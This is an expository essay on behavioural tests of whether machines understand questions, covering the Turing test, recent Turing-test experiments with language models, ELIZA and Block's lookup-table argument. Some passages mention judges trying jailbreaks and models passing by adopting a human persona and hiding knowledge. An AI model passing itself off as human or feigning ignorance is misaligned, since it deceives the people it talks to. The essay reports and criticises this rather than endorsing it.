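# Testing by behaviour whether a machine understands a question

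## Understanding a question and the Turing test

A behavioural test of understanding is an attempt to determine, only from what a system says or does, whether it understands the questions it answers. Teachers give such tests to students, and psychologists give them to children and animals. The best-known proposal for computers is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In this test, a machine has to pass for a human in a typed conversation.

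All such tests face the difficulty that an examiner who sees only the reply cannot tell how it was reached. Three people asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could all correctly answer "Austin" in different ways. One places Dallas in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas. Another has seen this exact question in a quiz book and remembers the answer. The third guesses, from a vague sense that "Austin" tends to appear near "Dallas" and "capital".

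### What counts as understanding a question

For testing, understanding a question can be defined as being able to answer it, its variants and its consequences from a grasp of its subject. A variant of the Dallas question might replace Dallas with Houston, which doesn't change the answer, or with Los Angeles, which changes it to Sacramento. A consequence is whether someone driving from Dallas to the state capital has to cross a state line. A person who knows the geography can answer all of these, but the reader of the quiz book knows only one word and so can't answer them all.

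A machine can answer correctly without understanding the question, and a single wrong answer does not rule out understanding, since people make slips on questions they understand. Sounding human is also different from understanding. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced his test, Turing imagined a player who is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and replies 105621, which is 100 too low. The mistake would make a machine seem more human, but it would not be evidence that the machine understood addition better.

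Whether a machine understands a question is separate from whether it is conscious, meaning whether it feels anything. Turing granted that there was a mystery about consciousness but did not think anyone had to solve it before asking how well a machine could converse. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) also treats consciousness and language understanding as separate topics with separate evidence.

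Some philosophers would say the working definition is too weak. John Searle argued in 1980 that a person who knows no Chinese could sit in a room, follow a rule book for handling Chinese symbols and pass out fluent replies without understanding a word. If Searle is right, good answers alone cannot establish understanding, however many there are, because symbol-handling alone could produce the same answers. Researchers disagree about this. Van Duijn and colleagues report that about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey accepted that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The textbook describes the disagreement as partly about words, which seems fair. The working definition leaves Searle's question open and covers the part of the subject on which answers can count as evidence.

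### Where a language model's answer comes from

The question now comes up most often about language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as those behind current chatbots. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in the training text more probable, and later rounds make answers more probable if people or automatic checks rate them highly. No one writes in a rule about state capitals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*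 (2025) that models learn their own strategies in training and that these strategies are inscrutable even to the developers.

The weights might therefore hold something like the quiz-book pairing, because the question and its answer appeared together in the training text. They might instead hold two separate facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, which the model combines when it answers. Either would make "Austin" the most probable next word. An outsider sees the word but usually cannot check whether the question was in the training text, because they have no access to it. Van Duijn and colleagues make the same point about psychological tests given to language models, where a right answer can come from keeping track of the situation, from memorised test items or from superficial cues in the wording.

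Many current systems also wrap the model in code, called a "harness", that can search the web or consult stored notes, so the answer "Austin" may come from a page the system has just retrieved. A tester has to decide whether to test the model or the whole system, because the two can have different abilities.

### Behaviour, internal processing and capacity

Behaviour is what an observer can record from outside: the questions, the answers and perhaps the time between them. Internal processing is whatever happens between question and answer. In a language model it consists of calculations, which a researcher who has the weights can record and change.

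Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude answers the Dallas question. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, they found activity that stood for Texas and that the model then used to arrive at "Austin". When they replaced it with activity standing for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". For this one question, that is good evidence that the model used the state to reach its answer, which the word "Austin" alone could not show. Van Duijn and colleagues count such interventions as the strongest evidence for claims about a model's cognition. They add that this evidence is scarce, partly because the work requires the model's weights, which restricts most researchers to small models and narrow tasks. A behavioural test works on any system and allows a direct comparison with people. Its evidence remains indirect, though carefully varying the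 questions can narrow the possible explanations.

A tester also needs to distinguish performance, which is what a system did on the inputs that somebody tried, from capacity (cognitive scientists usually say "competence"), which is what it could do over a whole range of inputs. A system can have a capacity and still fail a test of it. In a false-belief test, a child hears that someone moved an object while its owner was away, and has to say where the owner will look for it. A child who can follow other people's beliefs may still fail because the wording of the question is confusing. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot reply in the required format, even though, as van Duijn and colleagues note, the probabilities it gives to the alternative answers show the relevant ability. Success can also mislead, since a system that correctly answers "Austin" may be unable to answer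 when the question is about Houston. Understanding, on the working definition, is a capacity, and no tester can try every variant, so every verdict is an inference from a sample and depends heavily on which questions the tester includes.

### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and in his 1950 paper he replaced it with a game. A human interrogator sits in a room apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to find out by questioning which is which. The interrogator chooses the questions, which may concern almost anything. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the interrogator has to tell the machine from the human being. All messages go by teleprinter, which sends typed text along a wire, so the interrogator cannot judge by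 voice or appearance.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Such a machine would mislead its interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the interrogator simply guessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the five minutes as parts of the prediction, which anyone running the test can set differently, though many people have taken the 30 per cent as the pass mark. Turing left the scoring rather vague. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, observes that he fixed neither the length of a game nor the number of games. She also notes that some commentators ask only whether the machine beats chance, while others compare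 the interrogator's error rate with the rate in the original game between a man and a woman.

Two years later Turing described another version of the test in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). A jury replaces the lone interrogator, and its members question one hidden party at a time. They have to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the hidden party really is a man. Proudfoot explains that Turing worried jurors who feared embarrassment would otherwise say "machine" every time without thinking. To pass, the machine must fool a considerable proportion of the jury. Turing also became more cautious about dates, saying that with no questions barred it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance. IEEE Spectrum's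 *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* contrasts this remark with the common belief that he expected a machine to pass by about 2000.

Repeating the test reduces the role of luck. An unintelligent program might pass one game by accident, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that enough long games with skilled questioners can make this as unlikely as one likes. Repetition does not protect against a trick that reliably fools people, and simple chatbots have misled as many as half of the judges in small contests since 1991.

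### What the game was for

Writers disagree about what Turing thought a machine's success in his game would prove. In the introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, Jack Copeland quotes the philosopher Ned Block, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges and the cognitive scientist Robert French, who all took the game to define thinking or intelligence. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, describes this reading as the claim that a machine thinks if and only if its behaviour in the game matches a human being's.

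Copeland and Proudfoot both reject the view that Turing meant the test as a definition of thinking, and Turing's own words support them. In his 1950 paper he allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that the machine would lose the game. In a 1952 broadcast he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". For Copeland, success in the game is a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, just as breathing unaided is enough to show that someone is alive, although a living person may need a ventilator. Whether the test is a definition matters for the most famous objection to it, Block's imagined machine with a recorded reply for every possible conversation. A definition has to hold in every conceivable case, but Copeland argues that Turing needed only a claim about machines that could exist.

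In 1976 James Moor proposed a weaker reading, that passing the test is good evidence of intelligence, though later evidence can overturn that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the evidence is stronger when the games are longer and the people in them more skilled. Proudfoot objects that Moor makes the test an inquiry into the machine's inner processes. Turing had written in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself, and Proudfoot concludes that the interrogator's response is part of what makes a machine intelligent. This may well be the better account of Turing, but Moor's reading better suits someone who wants to know whether a system understood a question about Dallas. Proudfoot's is of little use for that purpose, because the answer should not vary with who is watching.

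Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, doubts that Turing was proposing a practical test. Gonçalves finds four line-ups of players in the 1950 paper, including one machine imitating another, and argues that varying the conditions like this is how thought experiments work. On this account, the 70 per cent forecast is a vivid way of describing a future in which people speak of thinking machines and nobody contradicts them. Turing did write that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment, but Gonçalves takes this, too, as part of the persuasion. The jury Turing described in 1952 is harder to reconcile with this reading, because someone who only wants an audience to picture a scene has little reason to worry about jurors who say "machine" every time.

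### The viva voce

The part of Turing's 1950 paper that bears most directly on understanding is his reply to Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that examiners already use the game without the second player, as a *viva voce* (oral examination), to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

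Turing then invented such an examination, in which the author of a sonnet defends its first line, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The author says it wouldn't scan, because the line would be a syllable short. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, so the author needs a different reason and says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner replies that Mr Pickwick, the genial hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds people of Christmas, which is a winter's day, and that he would hardly mind the comparison. The author answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

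The reason given in each answer here does not apply to the next question. Someone who had only memorised the poem could not answer a question about a word that is not in it, and someone who had also memorised a remark about metre could not use it to reject "winter", which fits the metre. Jefferson had called it "an easy contrivance" for a machine to signal feelings artificially, and Turing took the phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. Such a recording could not answer the examiner's questions about the poem.

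Turing wrote both parts of the dialogue, so it is a design for a test, not the result of one, and he gave no rule for marking it. His questions have also lost most of their value because the 1950 paper is widely available online, and a current language model has very probably been trained on the whole exchange. To learn anything from a viva on a sonnet today, an examiner would need questions that have never been published.

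## What a conversation with a judge measures

The judge in an imitation game chooses questions to find out which of two hidden parties is human, whereas the examiner in an oral exam chooses them to find out what a candidate understands. Recent experiments with language models recorded what judges asked, what they based their verdicts on and how often they were right.

### A three-party test of language models

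The fullest evidence comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The two cognitive scientists posted a first version in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study, with further experiments, in May 2026. In their test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then says which is the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as a judge and four as the human witness. The researchers preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses on record beforehand so that they could not choose one to fit the results.

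The experiment tested three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. A short instruction told a model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. A longer one also told it to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges chose each system as the human.

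| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge who cannot tell the machine from the person will pick the machine as the human about half the time. By that standard, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both passed when they had a persona, and judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 185 of 254 games (73%). Across all participants, both models would have exceeded Turing's forecast of 30% even without a persona, and ELIZA came within three points of it among the Prolific participants.

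Judges who click at random will also produce a score of 50%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. Such judges would have chosen ELIZA half the time too, but the judges in their study rejected it in 77% of games.

Because five minutes is short, the researchers repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific participants and chats of exactly 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa had scored 65% with Prolific participants in the short games, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, but they still could not reliably pick out the person against GPT-5 or LLaMa.

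### What the judges went by

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%. The model's weights were the same, and the longer instruction added a character and a way of talking, which would hardly help anyone understand a question. Judges also chose GPT-4o and ELIZA about equally often, although GPT-4o can explain a poem or solve an equation and ELIZA can do neither. A good measure of understanding would have given GPT-4o and ELIZA very different scores, and GPT-4.5's score would have changed much less with the persona.

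The judges' questions help to explain this. Jones and Bergen sorted the games by what judges asked about, and a game could fall into several categories. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's sample questions about sonnets, sums and chess do.

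Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a language model drop its instructions. Few judges did either, and the researchers could not tell whether the tactics worked or whether sharper judges happened to use them. If they do work, they expose a machine through a quirk of language models' design, which has little to do with what the machine understands. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Training text contains so many descriptions of falling in love or feeling the wind that a model can easily produce another.

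When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo (27% of games), or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some said they could "just tell". Judges were most accurate when they looked at how directly a witness dealt with questions, or noticed that a witness did not know something. One judge correctly identified a person who "didn't know something that any AI should know". Ignorance therefore made a witness seem more human, and to win, a model had to hide some of its knowledge. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won partly by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

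Judges also rely on style when they have an argument to read. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read short justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time, and length, typos and first-person pronouns all influenced their guesses. They were also less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. Examiners who want to mark answers on their merits therefore have good reason to do so without knowing who or what wrote them.

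### ELIZA

ELIZA is the classic example of a program that seemed to understand but did not. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966, using what *Learning the Treatment Process in Radiotherapy Using an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Chatbot* calls pattern matching. The program scanned each message for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked by importance, and chose the highest-ranking one. Each keyword came with patterns for splitting up the sentence and templates for building a reply from the pieces. If someone typed "I am worried about my exam", the program could match "I am", put the remaining words after "How long have you been", and change "my" to "your", producing "How long have you been worried about your exam?" The same rule works on "I am glorp about my exam", because nothing in the program depends on what "worried" means. When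 it found no keyword, ELIZA returned to something the user had said earlier or used a stock remark such as "Please go on".

The best-known script for Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. This was a shrewd choice because a therapist can answer almost any statement with a question, without knowing anything about the subject. People confided in the program and credited it with human feelings, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect.

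The judges' explanations suggest that ELIZA's 23% in the recent experiment often had a different cause. Judges chose ELIZA because it did not behave like the AI they knew. One found it sarcastic, and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA's method had not changed in sixty years, but the judges had met polite and helpful chatbots and now took evasiveness as a human trait. Jones and Bergen conclude that judges compare a witness with their own ideas of people and of machines. That would also explain how a machine can beat real people at seeming human, since a real person may not fit the judge's idea of people well.

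### Judges who read instead of asking

In a larger study, most judges could not ask any questions. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges for *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the preprint of a paper that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in October 2026. A typical test showed the judge one finished response and asked whether it came from a person or a machine. Three tasks involved language (picture captions, one-word associations and conversations), and three involved vision, such as naming the main colour of an image. The systems date from before 2025, so the figures are historical.

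The researchers averaged the shares of human and machine responses that judges correctly identified. Random guessing would score 50%. Human judges scored 57% on captions, 53% on word associations and 57% on conversations. They took conversations between two people for human only 64% of the time. In conversations between AI systems, they took Blenderbot, an older chatbot, for human 67% of the time.

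Most of the AI judges were simple classifiers, programs that the researchers trained on labelled examples to sort responses by numerical summaries of their wording. The caption classifier correctly identified 72% of human captions and 83% of machine captions, while human judges identified 67% and 46%. The classifier outperformed people who could check the pictures, even though it had never seen them and could not have known whether a caption was true. Identifying who wrote an answer is evidently a different skill from judging whether it is right.

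Some of this advantage came from practice. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as people had seen in a short session with feedback, people did better on captions, the classifier did better on word associations, and the two were about level on conversations. Classifiers tested on an unfamiliar system in the conversation task did slightly worse than people. General-purpose chatbots are less dependable judges. ChatGPT did poorly on conversations until the researchers gave it a worked example. In a separate study reported by Agarwal (2026) in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

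The captions also allowed a direct comparison between being right and seeming human. The captioning model GIT scored higher than another, BLIP, on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing for a person. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a half-hidden dog that people and a machine both mistake for a wolf, so the machine imitates people perfectly but is wrong.

### Objections to judging by resemblance

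Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford called the Turing test harmful in 1995. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, they objected that a program would have to "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble" to succeed, and they wanted computing to extend human abilities instead of mimicking them. The winning persona, with its slang and feigned ignorance, closely fits their complaint. A defender can argue that faking human limits takes some insight into people, so the deception is evidence of ability. This argument is weaker because the models didn't work out for themselves what would look human. They did much worse when told only to convince the judge, and Bergen remarks in UC San Diego's account that they seem better at appearing human than at figuring out how to do so.

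In another reply to the charge that machines pass by using tricks, Jones and Bergen argue that superficial faults can make a machine lose, but tricks alone cannot make it win, because it has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying. However, if the judge looks only at spelling, a machine could beat that person without seeming human in any other way.

When the human and the machine are both good at small talk, the judge can end up deciding by tone and typing style. The human witnesses were not coached, and the researchers acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

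Robert French made a different objection to the test in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagined islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls, and who test whether a thing can fly by seeing if anyone can tell it from a seagull on radar. Aeroplanes and bats would fail. French thought the Turing test likewise detects human intelligence and would reject any other kind. A judge could first ask people to rate, say, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, and then compare a witness's ratings with theirs. A machine that had not lived a human life would lack the right associations, however intelligent it was.

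In the word-association tests, human judges recognised a machine's associations only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, which suggests that French overrated what a judge would notice. The classifiers did far better, even on systems that were not in their training data, so the differences he predicted do seem to exist in the statistics. Intelligent machines might also fail the test, to which Copeland gives the usual reply that passing was never meant to be a necessary condition for thinking. The reply is sound, but it gives an examiner no way to interpret a failure. Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 and told them apart every time. One likely reason they give is that the model sometimes said it was an AI program and declined to answer. Such a reply fails the test at once but doesn't show whether the model understood the question.

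Unintelligent machines that pass are the more serious worry. Defenders of the test usually propose longer sessions and better judges, but the evidence for longer sessions is mixed. Tripling the time did not stop GPT-5 or LLaMa from passing. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their live test with a LLaMa model whose safeguards they had switched off, judges no longer had a perfect record, but they improved as the number of exchanges rose. None of these studies included sessions of an hour or more.

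Expertise seems to help somewhat. Zhang and colleagues' 33 AI experts recognised machine responses more often than other judges did, though they were no better at recognising human ones. In the three-party experiments, people who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate than the rest. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang and lunch spots. But even an expert judge in these tests is trying to spot machines, and would need a different task as well as more skill to learn about understanding.

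Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, argued in *The flawed Turing test* (2013) that a pass would be impressive from a machine built to track rats, but much less so from one built to pass the test. Suppose a school inspector is impressed by pupils' answers on the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart, and then learns that the school has taught nothing else for three years because the head expected those questions. The answers are no longer good evidence of a broad education.

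Language models fall between the two. Their developers trained them to continue text and give helpful answers, not mainly to play Turing's game. But Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that performed best. They reply that every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model without a prompt. Their reply supports the claim that the system passed, but it does not address Armstrong's point about how much anyone can infer from a pass about abilities outside the test.

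### The Questioning Turing Test

In *The Questioning Turing Test* (2020), Nicola Damassino proposed that the machine ask the questions and the judge answer them. The machine has to complete an enquiry, such as working out which famous person the judge has in mind, in as few questions as possible. The judge still decides whether the questioner is human, but the test also scores whether the questioner reached the right answer and how many questions it needed. Damassino compares the machine's scores with those of people who did the same task.

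Requiring a program to identify a famous person by asking questions removes ELIZA's main advantage. A program that keeps replying "Please go on" may sound human, but it will never find out who the person is. The added scores, for the answer and the number of questions, also don't depend on the judge's taste, since anyone can check them.

Efficient questioning does not require much understanding, though. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so twenty questions can single out one person among 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20). A program with a table of famous people and their attributes can do very well by always asking the question that splits the remaining names most evenly, without grasping what a politician or a singer is. The test measures how well a system narrows down possibilities, an ability more relevant than sounding human. An examiner who wants to know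 whether a system understands questions still has to ask it some and mark the answers.

### What a pass shows

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* accepts that machines can now be said to have passed the Turing test as first conceived, but treats this as one piece of evidence among many about chatbots' intelligence. A pass shows only that particular judges could not tell the machine from a person under particular conditions. In the three-party experiments, the judges were untrained, the typed chats lasted 5 or 15 minutes, the human witnesses had no coaching, and the researchers had chosen the persona in advance.

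A score depends heavily on the judges and the format, which makes it hard to treat as a property of the machine alone. LLaMa without a persona convinced 47% of judges on Prolific and 26% of undergraduates. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, judges who read finished conversations were 57% accurate, while those who questioned GPT-3.5 live were 100% accurate. Even a consistent score would not show whether the machine understood a particular question, because in most of these games nobody asked a question that would have shown this.

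## Whether the answers could have been stored in advance

Suppose a judge asks a machine a long series of searching questions about sonnets, sums and state capitals, and every reply is sensible. Someone could still have recorded the replies before the test for the machine to play back. The philosopher Ned Block argued that answers to every question a judge might ask could be stored this way, so the ability to give good answers, however broad, is not enough for intelligence. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. The argument applies equally to understanding, because if a recording could supply every good answer, good answers alone could not show that a machine understood the questions.

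### A machine that only looks things up

In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) traces the idea of stored answers to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's criterion without thinking in the ordinary sense. Block later turned the remark into a full argument against behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves or is able to behave, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

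Block first gave the behaviourist the best definition he could find. On this definition, intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". Because it refers to a capacity, it still counts someone who is paralysed, or who chooses to play dumb, as intelligent. It also leaves out the judge, whom a program like ELIZA might fool. Block then argued against the definition in five steps:

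1. A keyboard has a fixed number of keys, and people can press only so many of them in an hour. The number of different hour-long typed conversations is therefore enormous but finite.
2. In some of these conversations, everything that one party types is sensible. A large and clever team with enough time and money could list them all.
3. A very simple machine could search the list. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.
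4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything a judge could type in an hour, so it has the capacity in the definition.
5. The machine is not intelligent. Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers.

If all five steps are right, the definition is wrong. The example is also awkward for the working definition of understanding. The machine would answer "Austin" to the question about Dallas, "Sacramento" if the judge changed Dallas to Los Angeles, and "no" if the judge asked whether the drive from Dallas to Austin crosses a state line. Asking about variants and consequences can expose someone who has memorised a single answer, but not a machine that has stored an answer to every question the judge could ask.

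Block explained in a comment signed NedBlock (2010) on an internet forum that the programmers write a reply to every sequence of letters and spaces that would fit in the remaining time. This covers every possible question, so they would not have to be good at guessing what judges ask. In the 1981 paper, he suggested that they give all the replies one personality, such as that of his Aunt Bertha. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that they would also have to record pauses, because a judge would notice if Aunt Bertha divided 40803 by 203 as quickly as she added 347 to 702.

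### Why Block denies that it is intelligent

Block argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows a performance to mislead, to the extent that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. He is answering the objection that people judge intelligence by what a person or machine can do, and that he is therefore giving the word a new meaning. His example is a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and continues in this way. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones cannot lose both games. Anyone watching would think him brilliant until they learned the method, which he had read about in a comic book.

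Besides the echo, Block objects that the machine only matches text against a list, which is too simple a process to count as thought. In a footnote, he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no clever authors behind it.

Block holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it, a position he calls psychologism. On this view, the minds of intelligent beings can work differently from human minds. If humans met Martians who traded, joked and wrote scientific papers with them, and then learned that Martian minds used quite different mechanisms, it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were stupid. Block denies intelligence only to machines that retrieve answers stored in advance.

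Block argues that the lookup machine displays only the intelligence of its programmers. If it makes a pun, somebody on the team thought of that exact pun in advance. His argument doesn't apply to every program, because he accepts that people could build an intelligent machine by giving it general methods for learning and solving problems. What that machine then worked out would be its own achievement, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents produced them.

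### Time limits, current events and size

Answers stored last year cannot take account of this week's news. Block replies that a person can be intelligent without following the news, and that the team could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years. This reply preserves his argument about intelligence, but a tester can still ask about recent events. The machine can discuss a news report that the judge types in, because that text is among the possible inputs, but it could only be right by luck about a recent event that nobody has described to it. An isolated person would fail in the same way, so the failure would not prove that the answers were stored.

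The machine also depends on a known time limit, since its recordings run out. Block says people have limits too, and few could keep going through a test that lasted ninety years. A critic might say that people could in principle go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got tired. Block is happy to agree, because the critic is then relying on memory and attention, the inner workings that a behaviourist definition was supposed to do without.

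Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, even if no one could build it. The behaviourist made a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind. The practical obstacle is the number of strings the machine would have to store. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour-long test uses about 100 sentences, which makes 10^1500 possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

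The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that a system reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which every extra step multiplies the resources it needs. Block regards this as a concession, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the system. He also doubts that it would be enough. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body to predict what they would type. Its work need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, yet Block thinks it is arguably not thinking. He says the same of a robot that works out its behaviour from a description of someone's psychological mechanisms, though Shieber (2007) reports in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that Block later thought this last claim went too far.

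### Could the table be a thinking program?

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, disputes the fifth step, that the machine is obviously unintelligent. He first asks where its table of replies would come from. If an actor secretly answered the judge's messages as Aunt Bertha, that would plainly be cheating. If a vast crowd of actors instead recorded a reply to each possible next message, and the computer played back the one it needed, the judge would still be talking to actors, with a short delay. The crowd could work two messages ahead, then three, until it had recorded the entire hour. McDermott sees no point at which the delay becomes long enough to make this an honest entry, so he rules out tables that people have written.

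Block had already distinguished the table from a two-way radio. Someone at the other end of a radio hears the question before thinking of a reply, while the people who wrote the table never see what the judge types. This difference matters for deciding whether the machine has a capacity of its own, but it matters less to an examiner, because in both cases the good answers are evidence about the people who came up with them.

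McDermott then describes a table that no person wrote. Suppose a program models a mind well enough to converse as Aunt Bertha, and really is intelligent. Programmers often make software faster by doing some of its work before it runs. If a program repeats a step three times, for example, a compiler (the software that prepares code for a computer) can write out the step three times and remove the instruction to repeat it. McDermott applies the same treatment to the whole Aunt Bertha program. For each possible first message, the compiler works out what the program would reply and what it would remember afterwards, and replaces the calculation with the finished reply. It then does the same for every possible second message, and so on to the end of the hour. The result is a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that", which is equivalent to Block's table.

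The replies are the same at every stage of this process. McDermott finds no plausible stage at which the program would stop being intelligent, and concludes that if the original had mental states, the table has them too.

Block's argument needs two conditions. The test must have a fixed time limit, because otherwise the list would never end. The judges must also be unable to compare notes, because the table always gives the same replies to the same series of messages, and two judges who had typed the same things would find that they had received identical replies.

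McDermott's argument probably does not show that the table is intelligent. A long series of small changes can remove a property even if no single change does, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. The thinking in his story also seems to happen while the compiler is working out the replies. A student who works out answers and copies them onto a card may understand the problems, but the card does not. His argument does show that a stored answer may have understanding behind it. Someone who knows by heart that seven eights are 56 may also be able to explain why, so recall does not by itself show a lack of understanding.

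*Behaviorism and psychologism* (Ben-Yami, 2005) agrees with Block that the machine is not intelligent but disagrees about why. On this view, the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than the processes behind it, so the example supports a version of behaviourism. If that is right, a good enough behavioural test should detect the fault. But Block can stipulate that the recorded replies match an intelligent person's in any typed test of the agreed length. The difference would then have to appear somewhere else, such as in how the machine's words relate to events after the recording. Whichever of them is right about the concept of intelligence, a tester still has to know whether a machine like this could be taking the test.

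### How large the table would have to be

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and calculates how long it could last in the real universe. He measures conversations in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. English is quite predictable, and he uses a low estimate of about five bits a word, so each further word multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2^5, or 32, on average. Ordinary speech, at 200 words a minute, carries 1,000 bits a minute, or 16.7 bits a second.

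A complete table needs an entry for every possible conversation. Speech carries about 16.7 bits per second, so a test lasting *t* seconds requires about 2^(16.7*t*) entries. An hour of speech requires about 2^60,000, a number with some 18,000 digits. McDermott separately estimated the number of entries for typed messages of up to 500 characters and got a number with more than 17,000 digits.

The same calculation also gives the longest conversation that a memory of a given size can cover. A memory of *N* bits can cover conversations of at most log₂ *N* bits, even if each entry takes up only one bit. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) considers a memory the size of the universe that stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube whose sides are about 10^-35 metres long. This is far more than matter could store. Such a memory would hold about 2^610 bits,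 so it could cover at most about 610 bits of conversation, which is 37 seconds at 16.7 bits per second.

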